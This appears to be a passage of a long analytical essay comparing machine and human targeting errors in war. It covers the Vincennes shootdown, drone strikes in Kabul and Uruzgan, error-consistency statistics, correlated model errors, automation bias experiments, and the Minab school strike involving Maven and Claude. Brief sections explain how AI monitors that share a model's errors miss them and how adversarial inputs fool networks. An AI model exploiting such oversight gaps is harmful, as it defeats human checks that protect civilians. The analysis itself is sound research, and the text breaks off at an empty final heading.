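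A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist thought the petty officer might have fallen into scenario fulfilment, which Arkin expects machines to avoid. Convinced that he was tracking a fighter on an attack run, he may have unconsciously altered the data to fit that belief. The investigators also considered a simpler explanation, that he confused the plane's altitude with its distance, which really was decreasing.

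Cox, a Navy historian, offers a third explanation. The ship's computer first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then changed it to 4131, and the old number passed to an American jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet but not of the airliner. The 1988 inquiry does not give this explanation, but its timeline provides some support. About two minutes before the launch, an operator briefly called up 4474, which was then 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The airliner never went much above 385 knots. If Cox is right, both the computer's numbering and their own expectations misled the crew.

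Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because a fighter at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. The investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his system's data.

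This last opinion counts in favour of machines as far as the aircraft's height is concerned, but the system could not identify types of aircraft. Crowe thought the captain was right to fire because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered warnings. All of this was true of the airliner, so a target profile based on these criteria would have matched it.

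The ship's crew first reported that they had destroyed an F-14. Crowe then told the press that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal corridor, but the inquiry found that it had been climbing within the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The mistake soon came out because people in Dubai were waiting for the aircraft, but when a lorry driver is killed in a remote valley, there may be nobody to correct the record.

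### The white Corolla in Kabul

Soldiers can misjudge a target even when they have hours to watch it, rather than the minutes the crew of the Vincennes had. On 29 August 2021, an American team watched Zemari Ahmadi from the air for eight hours and still mistook him for a terrorist, The Intercept (2021) reports. Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation and was driving a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghans, and the Americans feared another attack before they finished leaving.

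The team believed the car contained Islamic State fighters and explosives. Their strike killed Ahmadi and nine other people, including three of his children. Seven of the dead were children, and the youngest was two, according to CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war.

Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to treat new information as support for what one already believes. Said told reporters, including Air & Space Forces Magazine, that Ahmadi had looked suspicious because he stopped at a place that analysts linked to Islamic State and the team saw a computer bag change hands. The airport attack had also involved a computer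 bag.

A computer bag is very weak evidence that a driver is planning an attack, because so few drivers are. Suppose that one driver in 10,000 in Kabul was planning an attack, and that attackers were ten times as likely as other drivers to carry such a bag. A driver with a bag would still have about one chance in 1,000 of being an attacker. The team seemed to give the bag more weight because they already suspected the car, and once the bag had added to their suspicion, the next ordinary errand would have looked worse.

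Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the strike. Said thought that analysts could easily have missed the child at the time. He acknowledged that he had weeks to study data that the team had to absorb in hours, while also tracking other vehicles and threats.

Said called the Kabul strike "an honest mistake" (Stars and Stripes, 2021) and warned against drawing wider conclusions from a very unusual case. According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, it raises profound questions about how the whole drone programme works. It is hard for outsiders to judge because Said's full report is classified, but something very similar had happened 11 years before.

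### Why more time did not help

In February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched two vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, for about three and a half hours. American troops nearby had heard that an attack was coming, and the crew assumed the vehicles were carrying the attackers. According to CNA, the vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the troops. Helicopters then fired on them, causing 23 civilian casualties.

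Extra time can make a mistaken suspicion worse if people use it only to collect details that fit. They can interpret a vehicle driving towards the troops as an attack, and the same vehicle driving away as an attempt to get around them. Extra time helps if somebody uses it to look for signs that the suspicion is wrong.

In Uruzgan, analysts watching the same video from another location did find such signs. Their descriptions were less aggressive than those the drone crew passed on to the troops, and they reported seeing children. But they could speak to the troops only through the crew, and the troops never learned about the children.

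A description can pass one person's suspicion on to others. The 2010 study warns about terms such as "military-age male", which implies a fighter, and "long-barreled weapon" for what may be a shovel. The officer who has to approve the attack hears the interpretation and may never see the scene. The "F-14" label on the Vincennes probably spread suspicion in the same way. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but the investigators could not tell whether they had each reached that conclusion independently. As with the Patriot batteries, their agreement proved little if they had all started from the same error.

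Soldiers' expectations can mislead them even when most of what they observe is correct. In Kunar province in May 2011, soldiers whose post had been attacked every day for a week saw four people digging and moving rocks on a ridge from which the enemy had fired before. None wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon on his back. The soldiers attacked, killing one girl and wounding four others. The girls were cutting grass for their animals with sickles, and they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass.

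Fear surely contributed in Kunar and on the Vincennes, where people thought they were about to die. The Navy doctors listed fatigue, stress and the strain of combat, but they were inferring the crew's state of mind after the event, so nobody can say how much each mattered. Heller relies on weaknesses like these when he predicts that machines will do better. But confirmation bias does not require fear for one's own life. The Kabul team were mainly trying to protect other people, so Arkin's expendable robot would have had no more reason to wait than they did.

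### Noticing, asking and waiting

People also catch mistakes that their equipment and colleagues miss. The helicopter crews in Uruzgan stopped firing when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes running from the vehicles, because Afghan women often dress that way. Nobody had told the pilots to look for such clothing. The crews radioed that they might have hit civilians, but it was too late for many of the passengers.

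Some people judged Flight 655 correctly while it was still in the air. One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" (a commercial airliner), and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. On the frigate USS Sides, which had less advanced equipment, Commander David Carlson aimed his missile radar at the aircraft to see whether it would react as a fighter would. It did not, and it kept climbing, so he decided it was an airliner. By Cox's account, he kept this to himself because he assumed the Vincennes's crew had better information. The inquiry records only that he judged the aircraft to be no threat. On either account, his judgment did not reach Rogers before Rogers fired.

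Asking whether a target is friendly helps only if the person who answers knows. Near Basra in 2003, two A-10 pilots noticed orange objects on a convoy and thought they might be panels marking friendly vehicles. They asked their controller, who said no friendly forces were nearby. The pilots decided the objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier and wounding four.

Local knowledge also helps. Lewis found that foreign troops in Afghanistan tended to cause fewer civilian casualties when they operated with Afghan forces, who could better tell a threat from normal behaviour. The comparison is rough, since commanders may have chosen to share the easier operations. But in one of CNA's cases, American snipers shot a man carrying something that looked like a weapon, and the Afghan police beside them then realised he was a local farmer.

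Soldiers can overestimate what they would lose by waiting. The 2010 study describes soldiers who wanted to cross a road and signalled traffic to stop. When one driver kept going, they escalated to force and caused a civilian casualty. They could have let the car pass and crossed behind it.

In Kandahar, a car came out of a side street straight at a military convoy. One soldier saw that the driver was arguing with his wife and not looking at the road. He shouted to the others to brace for impact, and they let the car hit them. A count of civilian casualties would not include that decision.

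## Whether machine and human errors really differ

The machines and soldiers described so far often made similar mistakes. A Patriot's computer classified a descending Tornado jet as a missile, and the crew of the *Vincennes* mistook a climbing airliner for a diving fighter. Misleading IFF results contributed to both mistakes, and the wrong labels then influenced what people nearby believed.

Critics can still point to six ways machine errors might differ from human ones. A machine may fail on things that would not confuse a person, and it may miss signs of doubt that a person would notice. Many machines may fail together, and they may repeat a mistake very quickly. An enemy may be able to cause a machine's errors on purpose, and its users may be unable to foresee them.

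Machine and human errors differ in kind if machines make an error that people never make. If both make it, but one makes it more often or on a larger scale, the difference is one of degree, and armies may be able to reduce it through better engineering or tighter limits on use.

### Failing on the same pictures

Two observers can be equally accurate and make quite different mistakes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how much two observers' mistakes overlap, using a statistic called kappa:

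$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Observed agreement is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share there would be if their mistakes were unrelated.

Suppose a soldier and a machine each label 90 out of 100 pictures correctly. By chance, both would be right on about 81 pictures and both wrong on 1, so the expected agreement is 0.82. If they actually agree on 90 pictures, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. In that case, both get the same 5 pictures wrong, and each gets another 5 wrong alone. Kappa would be 1 if they failed on exactly the same 10 pictures, and 0 if their mistakes overlapped only as much as chance predicts.

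Raw agreement would be misleading here, because two observers who are each right 95 per cent of the time agree on at least 90 per cent of cases even if they never make the same mistake (*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, 2021). Klein, Meyen and colleagues give a more intuitive reading of kappa in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025). For a machine and a soldier who are equally accurate, a kappa of 0.44 would result if the machine copied 44 per cent of the soldier's answers and produced the rest independently.

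In the 2020 study, people and neural networks sorted the same pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog and chair. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. For a set of pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, the average kappa was 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between people and a standard network, barely above chance. That network and another, designed to resemble the brain's visual system, made much the same mistakes as each other, with a kappa of 0.71, and these were mostly not the mistakes people made.

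Later work has made the contrast less stark. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found a kappa of only 0.23 between networks, about the same as the 0.22 between two monkeys, based on brain recordings. It suggests that biases in how researchers turned the networks' outputs into decisions had inflated the earlier figures. Klein and colleagues reanalysed results for 52 models and concluded that the gap between people and machines was probably real, but that many reported differences between models were too small to be reliable.

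Part of the gap arises because people who see a picture for a fifth of a second cannot take in the fine detail that a network can. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) report a test with many kinds of distorted pictures. The kappa between people was 0.43, while the best earlier models' kappa with people was 0.26 to 0.31. Blurring the pictures gave one network roughly what people saw, and its kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.37. Its accuracy also fell, from 78 per cent to the human average of 72 per cent. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) had reported the previous record, for a model that generates images. Wolff and colleagues think that model did well largely because it shrinks its input pictures, which also removes detail.

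Some of the newest models agree with people about as closely as people agree with each other. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes, and 34 of them were more accurate than the ten people who did the same task. Agreement between two people averaged a kappa of 0.49. Four of those 34 models reached about that level of agreement with people, led by Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic. The other 30 typically reached about 78 per cent of it. These results are rough because the test used only 80 pictures.

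Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, tested older networks on a wider range of distortions and found that no network's mistakes matched people's as closely as people's mistakes matched each other's. Both people and networks misidentified some misleading pictures. But people's accuracy fell fairly steadily as pictures got worse, whatever the distortion, while a network might do well with one distortion and fail badly with another.

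A low kappa can be harmless. Suppose a soldier gets 10 pictures in 100 wrong and a machine gets only 2 wrong, both of which the soldier also gets wrong. The machine makes no mistake the soldier would have avoided, yet kappa is only 0.31, because the machine is right on 8 pictures that the soldier gets wrong. Someone worried about strange machine mistakes should therefore count the pictures that the machine gets wrong and people get right. A low kappa can even be useful if a person checks the machine, because the person may catch mistakes they wouldn't make themselves. In the earlier example, with a kappa of 0.44, both were wrong on 5 pictures in 100, so the soldier had a chance to catch 5 of the machine's 10 mistakes. With the same error rates and a kappa of 0, both would be wrong on only 1, and the soldier would have a chance to catch 9.

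Machine and human errors in recognising objects differ only in degree, and the difference has narrowed. But these experiments used categories such as bears, clocks and ovens, and nobody had to work out what the people in a picture were doing. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a weapon would fire on a funeral that every soldier would recognise. Soldiers can also misread ordinary behaviour, as in Kunar, where they mistook girls cutting grass for fighters.

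### A hundred guns on one evening

Suppose an army puts the same gun at 100 checkpoints, and each gun has a 1 per cent chance of firing on an innocent car on any given evening. On average there will be one wrong shooting per evening. How much the number varies around that average depends on whether the guns tend to fail together:

$$\text{variance} = np(1-p)[1+(n-1)r]$$

Here $n$ is the number of guns, $p$ is each gun's chance of error, and $r$ is the correlation between the errors of any two guns, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the guns always fail together. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Each gun contributes $p(1-p)$ to it, and the part of the formula with $r$ adds the effect of guns failing together.

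| Correlation | Average wrong shootings per evening | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 99 |

If the guns' errors were uncorrelated, five or more wrong shootings would happen on only about one evening in 300. With a correlation of 1, nothing would go wrong on 99 evenings out of 100, and on the other one all 100 guns would fire on innocent cars. An army that tested these perfectly correlated guns for 30 evenings would have about a three in four chance of recording no mistakes. Even a correlation of 0.1 would make the variance in the number of wrong shootings about eleven times as large as with uncorrelated errors.

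Correlated errors also make a second check less useful. If their errors were independent, the two drones over the valley would both mistake the same lorry for a launcher once in 400 times. With a correlation of 0.5, they would do so about once in 38.

In practice, the errors of guns with identical software would not have a correlation of 1, because each gun faces different cars. The correlation rises when something causes all of them to err at once, such as drivers speeding home before a curfew. CNAS warns that a shared failure could also cause large numbers of weapons to attack their own side.

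An army might try to avoid this by buying from several makers, but studies of language models suggest that this may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guesses. More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found that errors overlapped especially when models shared algorithms, training data or an underlying model.

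In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Shared errors may not be the only reason the vote did worse than the best model, because weak models can also lower a vote's accuracy.

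A machine that checks another machine can miss errors that both would make. Wood and Rebera discuss handing oversight to a second machine, since it would not get tired or distracted. But when Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

None of these figures can serve as $r$ for a weapon, because recognising a launcher is very different from answering a law question. But they give an army reason to test whether two suppliers' systems fail independently before it relies on one to check the other.

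### What soldiers have in common

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that soldiers share doctrine, intelligence and rumours. The Army had trained its Patriot crews to fire early and trust the system, so another crew might well have made the same mistake about the Tornado. At Nasiriyah, the A-10 pilots who attacked the Marines all relied on the same false report about where friendly forces were.

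If headquarters warns 100 checkpoints that a bomber is driving a white taxi, guards at all of them will be more likely to shoot an innocent driver of a white taxi that day. The formula for the guns applies to these guards too, with a value of $r$ above zero. A strict order to fire on any car that crosses a painted line would raise $r$ further, because it leaves each guard less to judge for himself.

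People share errors even without orders or rumours. In the silhouette data that Athreya and Malladi used, kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so some pairs failed on mostly the same pictures while other pairs' errors had little in common. Xu and colleagues found that people's mistakes became less alike once the pictures were badly distorted. If the same is true of guards at dusk, they may disagree most when it is hardest to see.

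*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares machine and human errors in forecasting rather than in war. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, taken from earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The two figures may also come from different sorts of questions, so the true gap could be smaller.

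The same study found that the models' biases on different topics closely resembled those that human forecasters had before ChatGPT, which suggests that the models learned them from people's writing. That result is based on only five topics. If it holds more widely, a machine could spread a mistake that people made first.

Machines and soldiers therefore differ in degree here, though possibly by a great deal. Guards who have all heard the same rumour still differ in eyesight, nerve and experience, while copies of one gun have the same software and probably the same settings. An army has some control over this, since it can vary the guns' software and avoid sending every guard the same unconfirmed warning.

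### How fast a mistake repeats

How long a faulty weapon keeps attacking depends on how people control it. CNAS compares three kinds of control. A weapon that needs approval for every attack stops and waits after each one. A supervised weapon continues until its operator realises something is wrong and intervenes. A weapon that nobody can reach could, at worst, keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

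If one innocent car a minute matches the checkpoint gun's faulty profile, and the gun's supervisor takes ten minutes to notice, the gun may fire on ten cars. People can also repeat a mistake. The A-10 pilots at Nasiriyah attacked the Marines at least eight times before stopping.

But soldiers may learn from the first attack. The helicopter crews in Uruzgan stopped firing once they saw brightly coloured clothes. The gun's camera might record the same clothes after its first shot, but the gun would still fire on the next car unless its designers had programmed it to stop in response. The designers could make it wait after every shot until a person had looked at the result, but it would then be useless against a second bomber close behind the first.

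This difference is also one of degree, and it depends mainly on the weapon's ammunition and supervision. A loitering munition destroys itself in its first attack, so it cannot repeat a mistake, but a hundred launched together can all make the same mistake before anyone sees the first result.

### Noticing that something is wrong

A classifier can assign a label with high confidence to an object unlike any it was trained on. People can be just as confident when they are wrong. The petty officer on the *Vincennes* became more insistent as the airliner climbed, and the team in Kabul watched an aid worker for eight hours without giving up their suspicion.

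There is little evidence about whether machine or human errors are worse. In Spiro's study, all three models overestimated the likelihood of events by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, and their forecasts were less accurate than the combined forecast of a community of human forecasters. But those forecasters were practised at estimating probabilities and were not under fire. Comparing the models with soldiers would require asking soldiers how sure they were before each decision and then checking how often they were right.

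People can also have doubts about things that nobody asked them to check. The soldier in Kandahar was looking for attackers, but he noticed a husband arguing with his wife. A gun that measures only speed and distance cannot detect that the driver is looking at his passenger. Its designers could add a camera that tracks drivers' eyes, but they would first have to think of the problem. CNAS calls this a lack of common sense, because an autonomous system cannot go beyond its instructions. CNAS accepts, however, that a much more general system might one day take the wider context into account.

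The available evidence gives no reason to think that machines and people differ in more than degree in handling doubts about whether an object is a launcher or a lorry. But today's narrower weapons differ from people in kind when a doubt is one their designers never anticipated. This difference comes from how engineers now build these weapons, and it may not last. It also doesn't guarantee that soldiers will do better, since an officer on the *Vincennes* suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner and the ship still fired.

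### Errors that an enemy causes

Armies used decoys, disguises and false surrenders to deceive one another long before computers existed. Both people and machines can fall for such tricks, so human and machine errors are alike in that an enemy can cause them.

Different things may mislead machines and people, however. When pictures combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, people who choose either one go by the outline 96 per cent of the time. One leading network did so only 60 per cent of the time until Wolff and colleagues blurred its pictures, after which it matched the human figure. Researchers have also long known that some networks change their answer when someone deliberately alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Such errors do seem different in kind from human ones, because a guard looking at the same scene would find nothing odd.

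People have weaknesses that a machine lacks. An enemy can frighten them, bribe them or exhaust them with false alarms over several nights, whereas a gun that followed fixed rules would respond to the last alarm as it did to the first.

The scale of the harm is likely to differ too. A deception that works against one gun will probably work against every copy until engineers correct the software, whereas a trick that fools one guard may fail against the next, and guards who discover it can warn the others. CNAS therefore lists enemy hacking and manipulation among the possible causes of many weapons failing at once.

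### Whether anyone can see the mistake coming

CNAS argues that people control an autonomous system in two ways, by predicting where it will fail and by correcting it when it does. If they can't reach the weapon during an attack, they have to rely on prediction.

Being human gives commanders some advantage in predicting human mistakes. A commander knows without testing that a guard who has been awake for 36 hours may shoot too soon. The picture experiments partly support this, since Xu and colleagues found that one person's failure on a distorted picture predicts another person's failure better than it predicts any network's.

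Machine errors can be harder to predict because the software is often opaque. Wood and Rebera distinguish two forms of opacity. Some systems are understandable in principle but have too many parts for anyone to examine them all. With others, nobody could trace how an input leads to an output, however much time they had.

People can predict how a system behaves without understanding how it works. In *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025), neural networks read values from charts more accurately than people did, except when the charts were unlike those they had trained on. The size of their errors correlated strongly (0.98 and 0.94) with how much the new charts differed from the training charts. If the same were true of a weapon, an army could measure how much a battlefield differed from the weapon's training data before deciding whether to use it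 there. That difference is far harder to measure for a battlefield full of people, vehicles and smoke than for charts.

Engineers can also test a weapon's software on the same ten thousand scenes before every update, whereas a soldier tested this way would remember the scenes and get bored. And an army can fail to prevent human errors that it had good reason to expect, as the Americans did in Kabul after their earlier errors in Uruzgan.

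So this difference is also one of degree, and it varies with the design. Someone could have read the Patriot's criteria before the war and seen that a descending jet might meet them. Testers may find that an opaque network fails on some lorries without learning which feature of those lorries causes the failures.

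## Whether human checking catches machine errors

An army can have someone check each target before a weapon fires, even when nobody can predict where the weapon's software will go wrong. The check is useful only if that person rejects the wrong targets and approves the right ones.

Automation bias makes people overrule machines too rarely. In an error of commission, an operator acts on bad advice, for example by approving an attack on a lorry because the screen labels it a launcher. In an error of omission, the operator does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, despite other visible signs of trouble.

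Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the habit of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the *Vincennes* as an example and says that its combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian. The 1988 inquiry supports the weaker claim that the system showed the aircraft climbing. On either account, the crew would have done better to believe the system.

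### Identifying aircraft with a second opinion

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting on whether people catch machine errors. It tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. After five practice pictures with feedback, participants saw ten partly obscured aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of each aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy.

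After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could then change their minds. The experimenters told them that the recommendation came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right, regardless of the description.

People with a middling background in AI followed its advice most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice peaked at 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and that they come to see its limits as they learn more.

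These percentages include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they are not error rates. Participants also had good reason to want help, because they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than chance.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. They measured mistakes only on the easier pictures, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

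The cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed its advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested AI as for one still in testing, while this made little difference to the public.

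Both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice (in 44.4 per cent of trials for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public) far more often than they accepted wrong advice. These figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the cadets would have received AI advice on about 520 of the easier pictures, and the analysis covers 516. The analysis therefore seems to include many trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change.

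The cadets' results are encouraging, but they may not carry over to war. The AI's advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, and an army would be unlikely to buy such an inaccurate system. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors when their aid is consistently accurate. A reviewer who has just approved 500 sound targets has little reason to check the next one carefully. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission.

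Participants studied the aircraft and gave their own answer before receiving any advice, an advantage that many military reviewers lack. A reviewer in a command post often sees the machine's label first, and may see little else.

Experts seem to do better in other fields too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The evidence was much weaker when experts did something close to their real jobs. But expertise may not help people who have the wrong information, as the bombing of an Iranian school showed.

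### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Bloomberg reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*).

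The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the Iran school strike. In mid-October, officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The fullest account is a Bloomberg reconstruction based on unnamed officials, which the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

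The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, the elite wing of Iran's armed forces. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website, but the American targeting database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

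At least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to an earlier Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The tool was not connected to the official database, a 1980s system that often relies on people entering updates by hand. Others reviewed the same building several times in later years, but nobody corrected the entry. A more automated replacement for the database is years behind schedule.

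In the last days of February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The New Indian Express, planners had only days to assess and approve those targets. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and managing targets. With Maven, they did in several minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken staff hours in earlier wars. The school was entered in Maven under its old label, and Maven listed it as a recommended target for the first day.

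The target then went through several human reviews. Such reviews have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. According to The New Indian Express, confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. A lawyer told that a building is a Revolutionary Guard naval facility can correctly advise that such facilities are lawful targets without asking whether the building is still one.

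Intelligence officers are expected to check older targeting data against imagery, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The New York Times reported that the imagery targeting officials used was seven years out of date. Commanders can also order optional vetting, in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a target is. One former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this before the opening day of a war. It is unclear whether Central Command, which ran the campaign, did this vetting, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

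The Pentagon also had teams for preventing civilian harm, which helped to confirm that targets were military and to compile "no strike" lists that included schools, according to NHPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one from the teams reviewed the school, although such reviews had become routine. Officials could not say whether a review would have saved it. But the teams map the civilians around a target, so they might have found the school even if they had started from the same database.

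### What the software did and did not do

Officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. If the officials are right, these people made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning to mean the information was sound. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software was to blame.

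CNN's sources, as relayed by The New Arab, gave a different account. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but senior officers repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true of different people or programs, but they point to different remedies. Better warnings would help staff who never received one, but would do little about officers who already ignored the existing alerts.

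No published evidence shows that software chose the school on its own. Reports differ about the role of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which was embedded in Maven. Military Times reports that the military used Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes, while the Oman Observer says Claude does not directly create targets. Former military officials told Semafor that people were to blame because they had supplied the out-of-date information.

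The original mistake was therefore probably human, so the Minab case doesn't clearly show whether people catch machine errors. It is better evidence that several reviews may achieve little when every reviewer starts from the same false record.

A United Nations fact-finding mission judged that, in the Minab school strike, the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. It found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The White House responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

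### Why five reviewers may be no better than one

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer with independent information, such as new satellite images and reports from people who know the town, catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, leaving 20 wrong targets. Another reviewer, who sees only the data the software used, catches 10 per cent, perhaps because a few entries contradict themselves, and leaves 90.

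If both reviewers approve all 900 sound targets, about 2 per cent of the targets the well-informed reviewer approves are wrong, compared with 9 per cent for the other reviewer and 10 per cent with no review.

If an army tried to make up for weak reviews by using five reviewers, each catching 10 per cent of the mistakes that reached them, 59 mistakes would remain, almost three times as many as the single well-informed reviewer would leave. This figure assumes that the reviewers tend to notice different mistakes. If all five read the same record, an entry that convinces the first will probably convince the others, and close to 90 mistakes will remain.

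Reviewers can also wrongly reject sound targets. If the well-informed reviewer rejected 5 per cent of them, the army would lose 45. That loss may be minor when the targets are buildings that will still be there tomorrow. In missile defence, rejecting one real incoming missile could kill everyone the system was protecting.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

Lavender, a decision-support system that marked people in Gaza as suspected fighters, also had an error rate of about one in ten, according to Israeli intelligence officers. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, reported interviews with six of them. They said staff had checked several hundred of the system's choices and found that it was right about whether a person belonged to Hamas about 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved its widespread use.

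The sources said that, early in the war, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This would catch a woman the system had marked, since the officers did not expect women among the fighters, but not the more obvious danger of a man who had nothing to do with Hamas.

One officer who spends 20 seconds on each person could check 1,000 people in about five and a half hours. At ten minutes per person, the same work would take 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. An army that wants targets quickly therefore has a strong incentive to keep checks short, even when it has enough information for longer ones.

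The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot check either side's account against the army's records, and +972's sources were anonymous. The 10 per cent figure would also depend on whom the checkers counted as a member of Hamas.

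Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and attribute the way the army used Lavender to the levels of confidence that commanders accepted. Both accounts could be true, because a commander willing to accept one mistake in ten has little reason to require longer checks. But if commanders chose that risk, automation bias does not explain what followed. Officers who approved targets quickly would have been following policy, and training them to be more sceptical would not have changed that policy.

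### When a check is worth having

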